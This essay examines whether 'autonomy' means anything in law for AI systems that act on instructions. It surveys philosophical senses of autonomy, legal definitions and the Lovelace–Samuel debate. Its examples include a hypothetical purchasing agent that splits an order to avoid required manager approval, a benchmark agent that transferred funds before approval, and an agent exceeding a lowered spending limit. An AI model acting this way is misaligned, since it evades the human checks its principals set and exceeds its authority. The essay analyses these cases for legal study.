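# Is autonomy a meaningful legal concept for AI systems that act on human instructions?

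## The question and the senses of autonomy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now order goods, drive cars, trade shares and answer customers' questions without a person directing each step. Legislators, judges and engineers often call such systems autonomous. Yet people built all of them, trained or programmed them, and set them to work, usually by telling them what to do. The dispute is over whether "autonomy" then describes anything that should matter in law. The answer matters mostly for assigning responsibility. When such a system causes a loss, or commits its owner to an unwanted contract, a court has to decide who bears the cost.

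Some people think the word "autonomy" is empty when applied to a machine. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of popular claims about AI, puts this view most simply when it argues that someone outside an "autonomous" system has to determine its goals and rules, and the system then pursues its tasks within them. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). Its statement calls the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for artefacts, however advanced, and holds that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto them. From there, it is easy to conclude that the people behind the machine always answer for what it does.

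Others take the word seriously and worry about its consequences for liability. In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament reasoned, according to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, that the more autonomous robots are, the less they count as simple tools of their manufacturer, programmer, owner or user, so ordinary liability rules may be inadequate. If a system causes harm through learned behaviour that none of those people wrote or foresaw, perhaps nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

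Air Canada has tried a cruder version of the same idea. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It did not need to ask how the chatbot had arrived at its answer.

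Much of the wider dispute is about what "autonomy" means. According to an essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, people use the term for very different things and argue from irreconcilable positions. Someone who says machines cannot be autonomous because they lack free will does not contradict an engineer who calls a drone autonomous because it flies without a pilot.

### Self-government in persons

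The word "autonomy" joins the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. It first meant the right of a state to make its own laws, as Gransche recounts in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024). Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, made the decisive transfer from states to persons. He defined autonomy of the will as "the property that the will has of being a law to itself", as translated in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*. An occupied country may have excellent laws, but it lacks autonomy because the authority behind them comes from elsewhere. In the same way, a person is autonomous when the principles that bind her get their authority from her own will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains. For Kant, the law that a rational will gives itself must be one that could hold for everyone, so it cannot come from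 whatever a person happens to want.

Most modern writers use a less demanding concept called personal autonomy, which means acting on aims and principles that are in some sense one's own, in any part of life and not only in matters of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which includes the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them.

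It is harder to say what makes a motive one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes four families of answer. Coherentists require the motive to fit the agent's own point of view, for instance her desires about which of her desires should move her. An addict who does not object to the addiction passes this test. A second family requires the agent's motives to respond to a wide enough range of the reasons there actually are. A third requires that she be able to assess her motives in light of what else she believes and wants, and to change them. On this account, someone whose indoctrination left her unable to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". Incompatibilists deny that anyone governs herself if causes beyond her control fully explain what she does.

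Coherentists treat the origin of a person's attitudes as irrelevant to autonomy, while incompatibilists treat it as decisive. So whether an agent is autonomous when somebody else supplied its goals depends on which theory one accepts, and the same is true of people who got their goals from parents and teachers.

### Independence in operation

Engineers use the word in a more modest sense. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020), an explainer from its law school, describes a system that senses its surroundings and acts in them towards certain goals without real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators set the goals and the rules of conduct. This report calls this operational autonomy. It has three features that people overlook when they talk loosely about autonomy: it comes in degrees, it is always autonomy *from* someone, and it applies to particular tasks.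 A simple autopilot, for example, holds course and altitude by itself, but people still refuel the aircraft and take off.

One way to measure the degree of autonomy is to count how often the pilot has to intervene. The other is to look at how high-level the pilot's instructions can be. An aircraft that needs only "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" has more autonomy than one that needs coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. On this second measure, a system is more autonomous the less a person has to spell out, so acting on human instructions doesn't count against a system's operational autonomy.

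Recent work on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email, takes the same approach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Capability, as the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, instead concerns how well the agent performs on tests. A mediocre system that nobody supervises can therefore be more autonomous than a highly capable one that has to ask before every step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents on a scale where higher levels involve less user input and less code written by developers. These need not decrease together, since a thermostat runs for years without anyone's help even though people wrote or built in its entire rule.

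Scholars disagree about how far apart the engineer's and the philosopher's senses of autonomy are. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places weak autonomy, choosing the means to goals that come from outside, and strong autonomy, setting and revising one's own goals, on one continuum. Gransche thinks that using one word for both is mere equivocation. In Gransche's example, a self-driving car may choose the route, but a car with full autonomy could refuse to go to Munich today because it would rather rev its engine, and nobody would want to buy it. Wheeler is less willing to separate the senses so sharply in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI. Wheeler treats autonomy as control over one's own activity and borrows from the philosopher Margaret Boden three things that increase it: behaviour shaped by the agent's own experience,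 mechanisms that arise within the agent rather than from an outside designer, and the ability to reflect on those mechanisms and alter them. Machines can have some of each. Wheeler adds that full autonomy would also require an agent to form and revise its own life-plan, so learning from experience falls well short.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses yet another test, which is whether any principal, meaning a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, retains authority over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A system that its owner can still command is therefore not autonomous, however long it runs alone and however surprising its conduct. This test has some appeal for lawyers, who are used to asking who held authority over whom, but it gives little guidance on what happens when the system disregards its owner's authority.

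### Autonomy as a legal label

Law uses the word in both senses. The rule that doctors must obtain a patient's informed consent concerns personal autonomy. When legislators and standard-setters write about AI, they generally mean something close to the engineer's sense. *Mind The Gap* (2026) compares texts from the European Union, the OECD and the US standards institute NIST, all of which refer to varying levels of autonomy. The paper objects to treating autonomy as a single property that systems have more or less of, because it finds a break between different kinds of system architecture.

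As well as describing something, a label in a statute can decide whether a rule applies, which duties follow and who carries them. A company is a legal person although nobody supposes it has a mind, and a legislature may likewise call a machine autonomous without holding that it governs itself. The label causes problems when someone applies it on engineering grounds and then draws consequences that only personal autonomy would support, such as rights or blame. *Autonomous AI* (2023), a law journal article, proposes that lawyers recognise two concepts, Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy, and let the difference guide how the law treats AI systems.

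### Rules, goals and trained models

"Acting on instructions" is as ambiguous as "autonomous". An instruction can be a written rule in which a person fixes both the condition and the response, such as a rule that holds any order of £10,000 or more until a manager approves it. Anyone who knows the rules and the input can in principle work out the result.

A person who states a goal defines what counts as success but leaves the steps open. For example, the programmer of a route planner writes a search procedure and a measure of distance, but not the route from Leeds to Dover.

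A trained model is different from both. Developers adjust a very large number of values inside it until its outputs on examples or practice tasks score well, and no one writes a rule stating what it will do in a new case. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had doubts about the word "autonomy", but it accepted that people no longer program the actions of such systems "in a linear manner" and that the systems may do things their designers or owners did not foresee.

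Real products mix the three. A purchasing agent may be a trained model that receives its goal in ordinary English and works inside payment software full of written rules. Part of the dispute is whether training is a kind of programming. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports a distinction between automated AI, which people design or code, and autonomous AI, which makes its own decisions and learns from its environment, but a sceptic will answer that people designed the learning too.

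### Causing, blaming and paying

"Responsible" also has several meanings. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, as a storm can. A person is morally responsible when praise or blame is appropriate, and on a widely held principle, the control condition, people are morally responsible only for what they could suitably control. Legal liability is a duty, under some rule of law, to pay or otherwise remedy the harm, and it does not always depend on fault. If a dog bites a postman, the dog caused the wound, but in many legal systems its keeper may have to pay, even if the keeper took every reasonable care and deserves no blame.

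The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies adds to these accountability (the obligation to explain what happened) and the duties that come with a social role. Its claim that responsibility cannot pass to a machine is easier to accept than the inference people draw from it, that some human must be to blame instead. There may be nobody to blame, as with the storm. The victim can still have a remedy, because a legislature can make someone liable who is not to blame.

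### An order for 500 chairs

Suppose a firm tells its purchasing system to buy 500 chairs for at most £40,000 from approved suppliers. The firm's policy requires a manager's approval for any order of £10,000 or more. An approved supplier offers the chairs at £78 each, or £39,000 in total.

Version A follows a written table of rules. It finds the supplier on the approved list, checks the total against the limit, reaches the row for orders of £10,000 or more, and waits for a manager to respond. Version B is a trained agent with access to the same policy. It places five orders of 100 chairs at £7,800 each. The chairs arrive at the right price, but no manager sees the purchase.

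For Version A, "acted within its instructions" seems to mean that each step matches a row of the table. There are still two standards, though, because Version A can follow its programming exactly and breach the instruction. If the approved list is out of date, for example, it may order from a supplier that the firm removed last week. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a purchasing agent relies on a stale record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier without approval. If an employee had added a row telling Version A to divide large orders into lots of 100, it would have produced the same five orders as Version B, but a person would have specified the split.

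Version B is harder. It followed the wording of the request (500 chairs, under £40,000, an approved supplier) and of the approval policy, since no single order reached £10,000. But it defeated the policy's purpose, which was to have a manager review large commitments. This is known as specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated objective in a way its author did not want. Splitting the purchase also increased Version B's operational autonomy, because it removed the one human check the firm had built in.

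Auditors have long known human buyers to do this. Palm Beach County's *Splitting Purchases* (2025), guidance from a Florida local government, defines a split purchase as the *intentional* division of a purchase to stay within limits and evade procurement requirements. A buyer who orders twice because two requests came in on different days does not meet that definition. Version B may have worked out that small orders escape review, or training may have left it with a habit of ordering in hundreds. The five invoices look the same in both cases, so applying a rule that depends on intention requires some other way to tell them apart.

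Current agents have behaved similarly in tests. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, an agent running on Google's Gemini had a manager's approval to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that supported $51,800, asked for approval of the larger sum, read that the request was still pending, and transferred the money 85 seconds later. The manager approved the sum about three minutes after that. Although the amount was right, the run scored zero because the agent needed approval before making the transfer. Another attempt that waited for approval of the same $51,800 earned full marks.

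Sometimes it is hard to say which instruction counts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, notices the mistake, and lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal that follows the original instruction but exceeds the limit now in force.

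### Three questions to keep apart

To decide whether the system went beyond what anyone specified, one compares its conduct with the words of the request, the standing rules, their purpose and the authority in force at the time. These comparisons can give different results, as the chair order shows.

Whether the system is self-governing depends on where its aims come from, how it relates to them, and which theory of autonomy is right. A human buyer would be self-governing whether they split the order or waited for the manager.

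Who is responsible for the result is a separate question from whether the buyer or system governs itself. The firm may well have to pay both for chairs that its human buyer ordered against instructions and for chairs that Version A ordered from a stale list, although the buyer governs herself and Version A, a table of rules, does not. Sceptics who conclude that a system's makers are to blame because it does not govern itself have skipped this question, and so have those who conclude that nobody is responsible because nobody specified the result.

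## How legal texts define autonomy in machines

Legislators and officials mostly define autonomy to settle which machines a set of rules covers, but they disagree on how to define it. In some texts, a system is autonomous if it runs without human intervention. Other texts define autonomy by whether the system works by inference instead of following rules that people wrote, whether people can predict its output, or whether its user can control that output. A thermostat is autonomous under the first test but not under the others, so whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on which test the drafter picks.

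### Running without human intervention

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, adopts a leading definition of AI from an OECD expert group. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Autonomy appears only in its second sentence, under which AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". This sets no minimum, so a system with almost no autonomy would still be AI if it made such inferences.

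The European Union's AI Act made autonomy a condition for counting as an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which infers how to generate outputs and may adapt after deployment. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how to apply this definition. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

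The EU AI Act's autonomy condition is easy to meet. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission takes this to exclude systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system still counts as independent even if a person has to type in every input, as long as nobody controls its output by hand or specifies it exactly. On this reading, a pocket calculator seems to meet the condition, because someone who types in a long multiplication has not specified the answer.

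The guidelines also show how much a system's independence depends on how it is used. The same recruitment software can produce a recommendation if a person evaluates the candidate it suggests, or a decision if the employer applies the suggestion automatically.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a stricter test. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that steers and brakes by itself for an hour is therefore not travelling autonomously if someone is watching the road, ready to take over.

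Under the British wording, whether a car is travelling autonomously can depend on whether someone is watching the road, as a fatal accident in Arizona shows. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, describes how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake, but emergency braking was switched off to reduce the potential for erratic driving. Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene, but police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a television show for the previous twenty minutes. Chesterman describes the car as operating autonomously. By the British definition, it was not travelling autonomously while the driver watched the road. It arguably was once the driver turned to the show, although its software had not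 changed.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, because the definition depends on whether the weapon needs an operator to intervene. British law, by contrast, does not treat a car as autonomous if a supervisor is ready to step in.

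### Inference instead of written rules

The AI Act excludes ordinary software mainly through its inference condition, because so few systems fail its autonomy condition. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission gives the example of a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.

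Recital 12 uses "infer" both for producing an output from an input and for deriving a model or algorithm from data. Almost any program produces outputs from inputs, so the first meaning does not distinguish a trained model from a spreadsheet. The Commission therefore ties the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the phase in which people build the system. The inference test then depends largely on whether people wrote the system's rules or a technique such as machine learning derived them. A model whose parameters never change after release can pass, because the Act makes adaptation after deployment optional.

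The Commission's examples do not fit that account well. The Commission treats early medical expert systems as AI, although they draw their conclusions from knowledge that human experts encoded. It excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a formula. It also excludes linear and logistic regression, even though these methods fit their parameters to data. The Commission suggests that long and settled use may indicate that a system does only "basic data processing".

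These results are hard to derive from the wording of recital 12. People supplied all of the expert system's medical knowledge, whereas nobody wrote down the chess program's moves, and the program may well beat its author. The familiarity of a technique seems to have influenced the results, along with the source of its rules.

The guidelines are also unclear about how inference relates to autonomy. In one paragraph the Commission calls the capacity to infer key to bringing about a system's autonomy. A few paragraphs later it says the term "autonomy" refers to a system's ability to interact with its environment, not to the choice of a technique such as machine learning. The later paragraph fits the Act better, since Article 3(1) lists autonomy and inference as separate elements. A thermostat has autonomy but makes no inferences. A trained medical model whose every suggestion goes to a doctor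 makes inferences but has little independence in what happens to the patient.

The Act allows an AI system's objectives to be implicit, and the Commission accepts that implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. This partly addresses the worry about behaviour that nobody specified. But an explicit objective that a developer has encoded directly, such as a quantity to minimise, satisfies the definition just as well.

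### Unpredictable output and limited control

The Law Commission defines autonomy as an AI system's ability to complete objectives "with limited or no human input, control or oversight". Its example is AlphaGo, a program that chose its own moves in the board game Go against professional players, although a person had to place the stones. The Commission treats learning as a separate property, adaptiveness. AlphaGo showed adaptiveness by using strategies nobody had expressly taught it, including a move that expert observers thought unwise but that later proved sound.

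Elsewhere in the paper, the Law Commission uses "autonomous" more narrowly. It says older rule-based systems are not autonomous or adaptive "in the same way" as modern AI, because people provide their rules, the same input produces the same output, and they are more predictable. None of these reasons appears in its definition. A rule-based autopilot can hold a course for hours without human input, so it has a fair amount of autonomy under that definition.

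The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers and judges that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, treats unpredictability as central to autonomy. Its final legal statement on liability for AI harms, published in July 2026, defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to a summary by the law firm Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), "autonomous" refers to an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and the user's limited ability to control the output.

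Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce used this definition in its draft and kept it after consultation. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the Taskforce chose autonomy because AI has no agreed definition and because autonomy is the new characteristic of AI most closely connected with legal uncertainty. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), a commentary on the draft, at first expresses unease about the choice because the dictionary defines autonomy as self-government. It explains that the draft uses the word for systems that generate outputs nobody programmed, which seems to exclude rule-based automation.

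A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the Taskforce's definition "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". One complication is that all three features depend partly on people. Whether an output is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it, since a developer who has run thousands of tests may foresee an output that surprises a customer. If researchers found a reliable way to forecast and explain a model's answers, the model would become less autonomous in the Taskforce's sense, even though its behaviour had not changed. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, a car still travels autonomously even if engineers can predict what it will do.

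A system can also have some of the three features without the others. If a spam filter reliably blocks every message containing a certain phrase but nobody can say why, its output is predictable even though its reasoning is opaque. Anyone can read the code of a simple chess program, yet few people could predict its next move without running it.

Robolawyer goes further than the Taskforce's three features by equating unprogrammed outputs with non-deterministic ones. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Developers can run a trained model deterministically, but its owner may still be unable to predict how it will answer a new question. Conversely, a program that simulates dice rolls is non-deterministic, even if its author wrote every line.

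Chesterman mentions a real program of this second kind, Random Darknet Shopper. Two Swiss artists gave it up to $100 a week in Bitcoin and had it buy random items from hidden parts of the internet for delivery to an exhibition. After it bought a bag of ecstasy pills, police seized the exhibition, but the prosecutor brought no charges. The artists could not predict or choose the purchases, and nobody approved them individually. But the program was doing what they had built it to do, and its purchases were unpredictable because they had instructed it to buy at random.

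### The tests applied to three systems

The chair order from the previous section shows how the tests differ. Version A, the written table, waits for a manager to approve the purchase, while Version B, the trained agent, splits it into five smaller orders that need no approval.

| System | No human intervention | Inference, not written rules | Unpredictable output | Limited user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
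| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Version A (table of rules) | Only for orders below £10,000 | No | No, to anyone with the table and the supplier list | No |
| Version B (trained agent) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as to how it divided the order | Partly: the firm set the price limit and quantity, but not the split |

Version A meets the AI Act's autonomy condition but falls outside the Act because people wrote the rules that Version A follows. The case would be closer if the firm replaced the table with an expert system that reasoned from a buyer's encoded knowledge, even if the expert system always placed the same orders as the table. The Taskforce's definition would probably exclude Version A too, since anyone with the rules could work out each order in advance.

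Version B is at least partly autonomous on every test, but it ran without human intervention on this purchase because of its behavior, not its design. The AI Act covers systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and the firm designed Version B to stop for a manager. Under a definition based only on design, both versions would have the same human check.

### Grading agents by the user's role

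*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents on a scale of five levels, each of which it names after the part the user plays:

- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time.
- The agent leads when the user is a *consultant*, but it asks for advice and preferences along the way.
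- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to take a consequential step.
- An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

The same model can work at any of these levels. If a user asks for research on the economic effects of generative AI, an agent at the lowest level might suggest search terms while the user reads. An agent at the highest level would find the data, run the analysis and deliver a finished report. The scale is more informative than a bare condition of "some" autonomy because it shows what the human still does.

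In the chair order, the firm meant its manager to be an approver. In Version B, the manager was at most an observer, who could have found the five orders in a log. The paper recognises part of this difficulty when it asks how an agent can reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The designer chooses the level of autonomy, but the agent's judgement affects whether the user actually plays the role that goes with it.

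The paper proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Version B's certificate would presumably set the limit at "approver", so the split order would be evidence that Version B had operated above its permitted level. A court could then compare the agent's conduct with a definite limit.

The paper suggests finding an agent's level by running it on a task with no help, then adding help until it reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This fits awkwardly with the paper's separation of autonomy from capability, since a more capable agent will usually need less help. The test also measures whether the agent *can* finish alone, while a lawyer would often want to know whether it stops when it should. If the task were only to obtain 500 chairs for under £40,000, Version B would get the highest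 autonomy level by skipping the approval.

The scale also differs from the AI Act because the paper's "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI system. An agent that consults its user at every turn could therefore have a low level of autonomy even if no human is involved. Under recital 12, which concerns independence from *human* involvement, the two systems together would be highly autonomous.

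### Different problems under one word

Chesterman argues that lawyers are wrong to treat autonomy as a single quality of AI systems. On his account, people who call a system autonomous typically mean that it makes decisions without further human input, not that it has desires or values of its own. In his view, the transfer of decision-making from people to machines is what needs attention, and it raises different problems in different settings.

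With driverless cars, the problem is managing risk. Road law generally assumes a driver, so legislators have to decide who pays for an accident and who commits an offence when a car has no driver. Chesterman regards these as practical questions that amended rules can settle, even if the amendments are complicated. Few people object in principle to a machine that drives more safely than a person.

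Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether anyone should delegate a decision to kill to a machine. Better engineering would not answer the objection that this is wrong in itself, which would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon that never hit an unintended target.

When public authorities hand decisions to algorithms, the problem is legitimacy. Chesterman describes an English taxpayer who received a penalty for filing late and objected that a computer had generated the notice requiring a return. The statute provided for notices from "an officer of the Board", and the judge held that this meant a "flesh and blood" officer. It made no difference whether the computer had applied the rules correctly. European data protection law similarly lets people, in certain cases, demand human intervention when they contest a decision made by a machine alone.

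The distinction helps to explain why no single definition has won. Someone worried about accidents has good reason to care about unpredictability, because it is hard to guard against what you can't foresee. For the tax notice, only human involvement mattered, and even the simplest program would have failed. A statute that used the Taskforce's definition to protect taxpayers would miss most of the software that sends routine notices. A liability law that used the directive's wording to define AI would cover thermostats.

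Chesterman himself says autonomy ordinarily means deciding without further human input, a definition broad enough to have the same effect. He separates automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous ones, which need no input from a driver. This distinction works for cars, where the supervisor is easy to identify, but is less useful for a purchasing agent whose owner could check every order and never does.

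### Whether the term is empty

None of these texts requires a system to exceed its instructions, and some of the accompanying rules require it to stay within limits set by people. Under the self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously both safely and legally. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons that complete engagements in line with the intentions of commanders and operators. A car that ignored speed limits or a weapon that chose its own war aims would be no more autonomous under these definitions, and the car would be unlawful and the weapon in breach of policy.

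The AI Act requires only an output that no person has exactly specified, so a completely obedient system can meet its definition of autonomy. For example, a route planner that picks the roads from Leeds to Dover does what its user asked, even though the user didn't specify the roads. An obedient system can also have the Taskforce's features, as Random Darknet Shopper shows.

So sceptics are right that a system can be "autonomous" in law while only carrying out human instructions. But the term is still meaningful, because it distinguishes some systems from others and affects how rules apply to them. The British definition separates a car with a watchful driver from one without, and the directive separates a weapon that picks its own targets from one that fires only at targets an operator has selected. The Taskforce's features also affect liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for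 harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system does without human input, the more likely English law is to hold its developer liable.

The objection that autonomy has little legal meaning is strongest against the autonomy condition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. If the EU deleted the condition, the Act would cover few additional systems, because the definition also requires a system to infer, and tools that people operate entirely by hand rarely do. The level of autonomy still has some use, since the European Commission tells providers to consider it when they design human oversight.

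These definitions give equally little support to the claim that calling a system autonomous proves nobody is responsible. A court's finding that a car was travelling autonomously establishes that no person was driving or watching, but does not establish whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the crash. The Taskforce's definition comes closer to addressing foreseeability, because it covers outputs that people could not predict and, in the draft's terms, had not programmed. A sceptic can still reply that people programmed the process that produced those outputs.

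## The argument that a machine cannot exceed its programming

The argument that people programmed the process, whatever came out of it, is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace gave an early version in 1843, and judges have repeated it in disputes over contracts that software made. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, put it most forcefully in 1960, when he held that a machine produces only what people have put into it. That claim can mean several things, and although some are true of every machine, others are false of Samuel's program.

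### From Lovelace to Samuel

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She translated an article about it and added her own notes. In Note G, she warned against exaggerating its powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate analytical truths.

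Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the word "only" is not Lovelace's. In Note F, she observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided people knew the series of operations to go through. Her example was the motion of the moon, where published calculations of some 295 coefficients agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to remove errors of computation. She also showed how 25 operation cards could produce the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in mathematical analysis, for as long as anyone cared to run them. She therefore knew the engine would print numbers no person had seen, but she did not think it would find the method for calculating them.

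The claim had already become a slogan by the time engineers were building the first flexible electronic computers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good recalled hearing at one symposium after another that computers never do anything beyond their programming unless they break down. Good thought the cliché had helped explain early machines to newcomers but was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by showing that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image, in which the two equal sides swap places.

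*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), disputes the claim that a machine cannot exceed its programming. Wiener complained that people took this claim to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and so dismissed the dangers. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", citing IBM's draughts program as his main evidence.

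Samuel answered in the same journal four months later. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He added that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

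Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet he expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only they could do. He never argued that machines are incapable, so a very capable machine does not by itself refute his argument.

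### How the draughts program learned

Wiener describes the learning in outline. A simple game-playing program gives a numerical weight to each of several features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. In the simplest case it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and plays the move with the highest total:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

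A program of this kind plays rigidly, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it again. A learning program also uses a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights best match the games won rather than those lost or drawn, and resumes with the new weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gives a piece a weight of 5 and mobility a weight of 2. One move wins a piece but loses three points of mobility, so it scores 5 − 6 = −1. Another wins no piece but gains one point of mobility, so it scores 2, and the program plays it. If the program then lowers the weight of mobility to 1 based on the record of games, the first move scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the second scores 1, so the program takes the piece. The programmer chose the features and the procedure for revising the weights, but did not tell the program to take the piece.

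Samuel and Wiener could both accept this description. For Samuel, the programmer had supplied the aim of winning and the rules for revising the weights, so everything the program did to pursue that aim derived from the programmer. Wiener emphasised what the programmer had left open. He granted that the set of features was fixed, but after 10 to 20 hours of play the program was markedly better than the man who wrote it, and people who had played against it found originality both in its tactics and in how it weighted them.

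### The argument in steps

With a step added to reach a conclusion about responsibility, Samuel's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has no will of its own. Unless it malfunctions, its instructions determine what it does.
2. People supply all of those instructions, including any rules by which the machine changes its own behaviour.
3. So nothing comes out of the machine that people have not put in.
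4. So any intention the machine seems to have is the programmer's, or follows from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.
5. People are responsible for whatever comes out of a machine because they put it in.
6. So, malfunctions aside, people are responsible for everything a machine does.

Steps 1 to 4 restate Samuel's reply. He did not state step 5 in that reply, though his 1981 complaint about blaming the computer comes close to it. Sceptics need step 5 to show that autonomy makes no difference to who is responsible for a harm.

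The exception for malfunctions covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where a machine in working order gives a false answer. A program that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion because the method is fallible. Version B, the trained purchasing agent, may have been working properly when it split the order for 500 chairs and so avoided the manager. A defender of the argument therefore cannot dismiss that purchase as a malfunction and has to show that somebody put the order-splitting behaviour into the program.

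### Four meanings of "put in"

On a causal reading, step 3 means that what people supplied caused every output. This is true of any machine, as long as inputs from its surroundings are counted as causes too. The draughts program's weights depended on its opponents' moves as well as on Samuel's code, and a purchasing agent's order depends on suppliers' prices. But neither would have produced any output if people had not built it.

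An authorship reading is stronger, because it requires people to have written the content of the output. This is true of Version A, the purchasing system that follows a written table, because people wrote every response in the table. It is not true of Lovelace's engine, because she wrote the procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, not the numbers themselves. One could reply that the numbers were implicit in the procedure, but in that sense whoever wrote down the axioms of geometry put in every theorem. "Put in" would then mean only that the procedure produced the numbers, which is the causal reading again.

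On a foresight reading, the argument means that people could have known what the machine would produce. With enough time, a person can work out what a deterministic program will do with a given input, but often only by carrying out the same calculation, which is little help to someone deciding whether to run it. People can also foresee the general kind of output without foreseeing the particular one. The artists who built Random Darknet Shopper could not know that it would buy ecstasy, but they had set it to buy at random in a part of the internet where people sell drugs.

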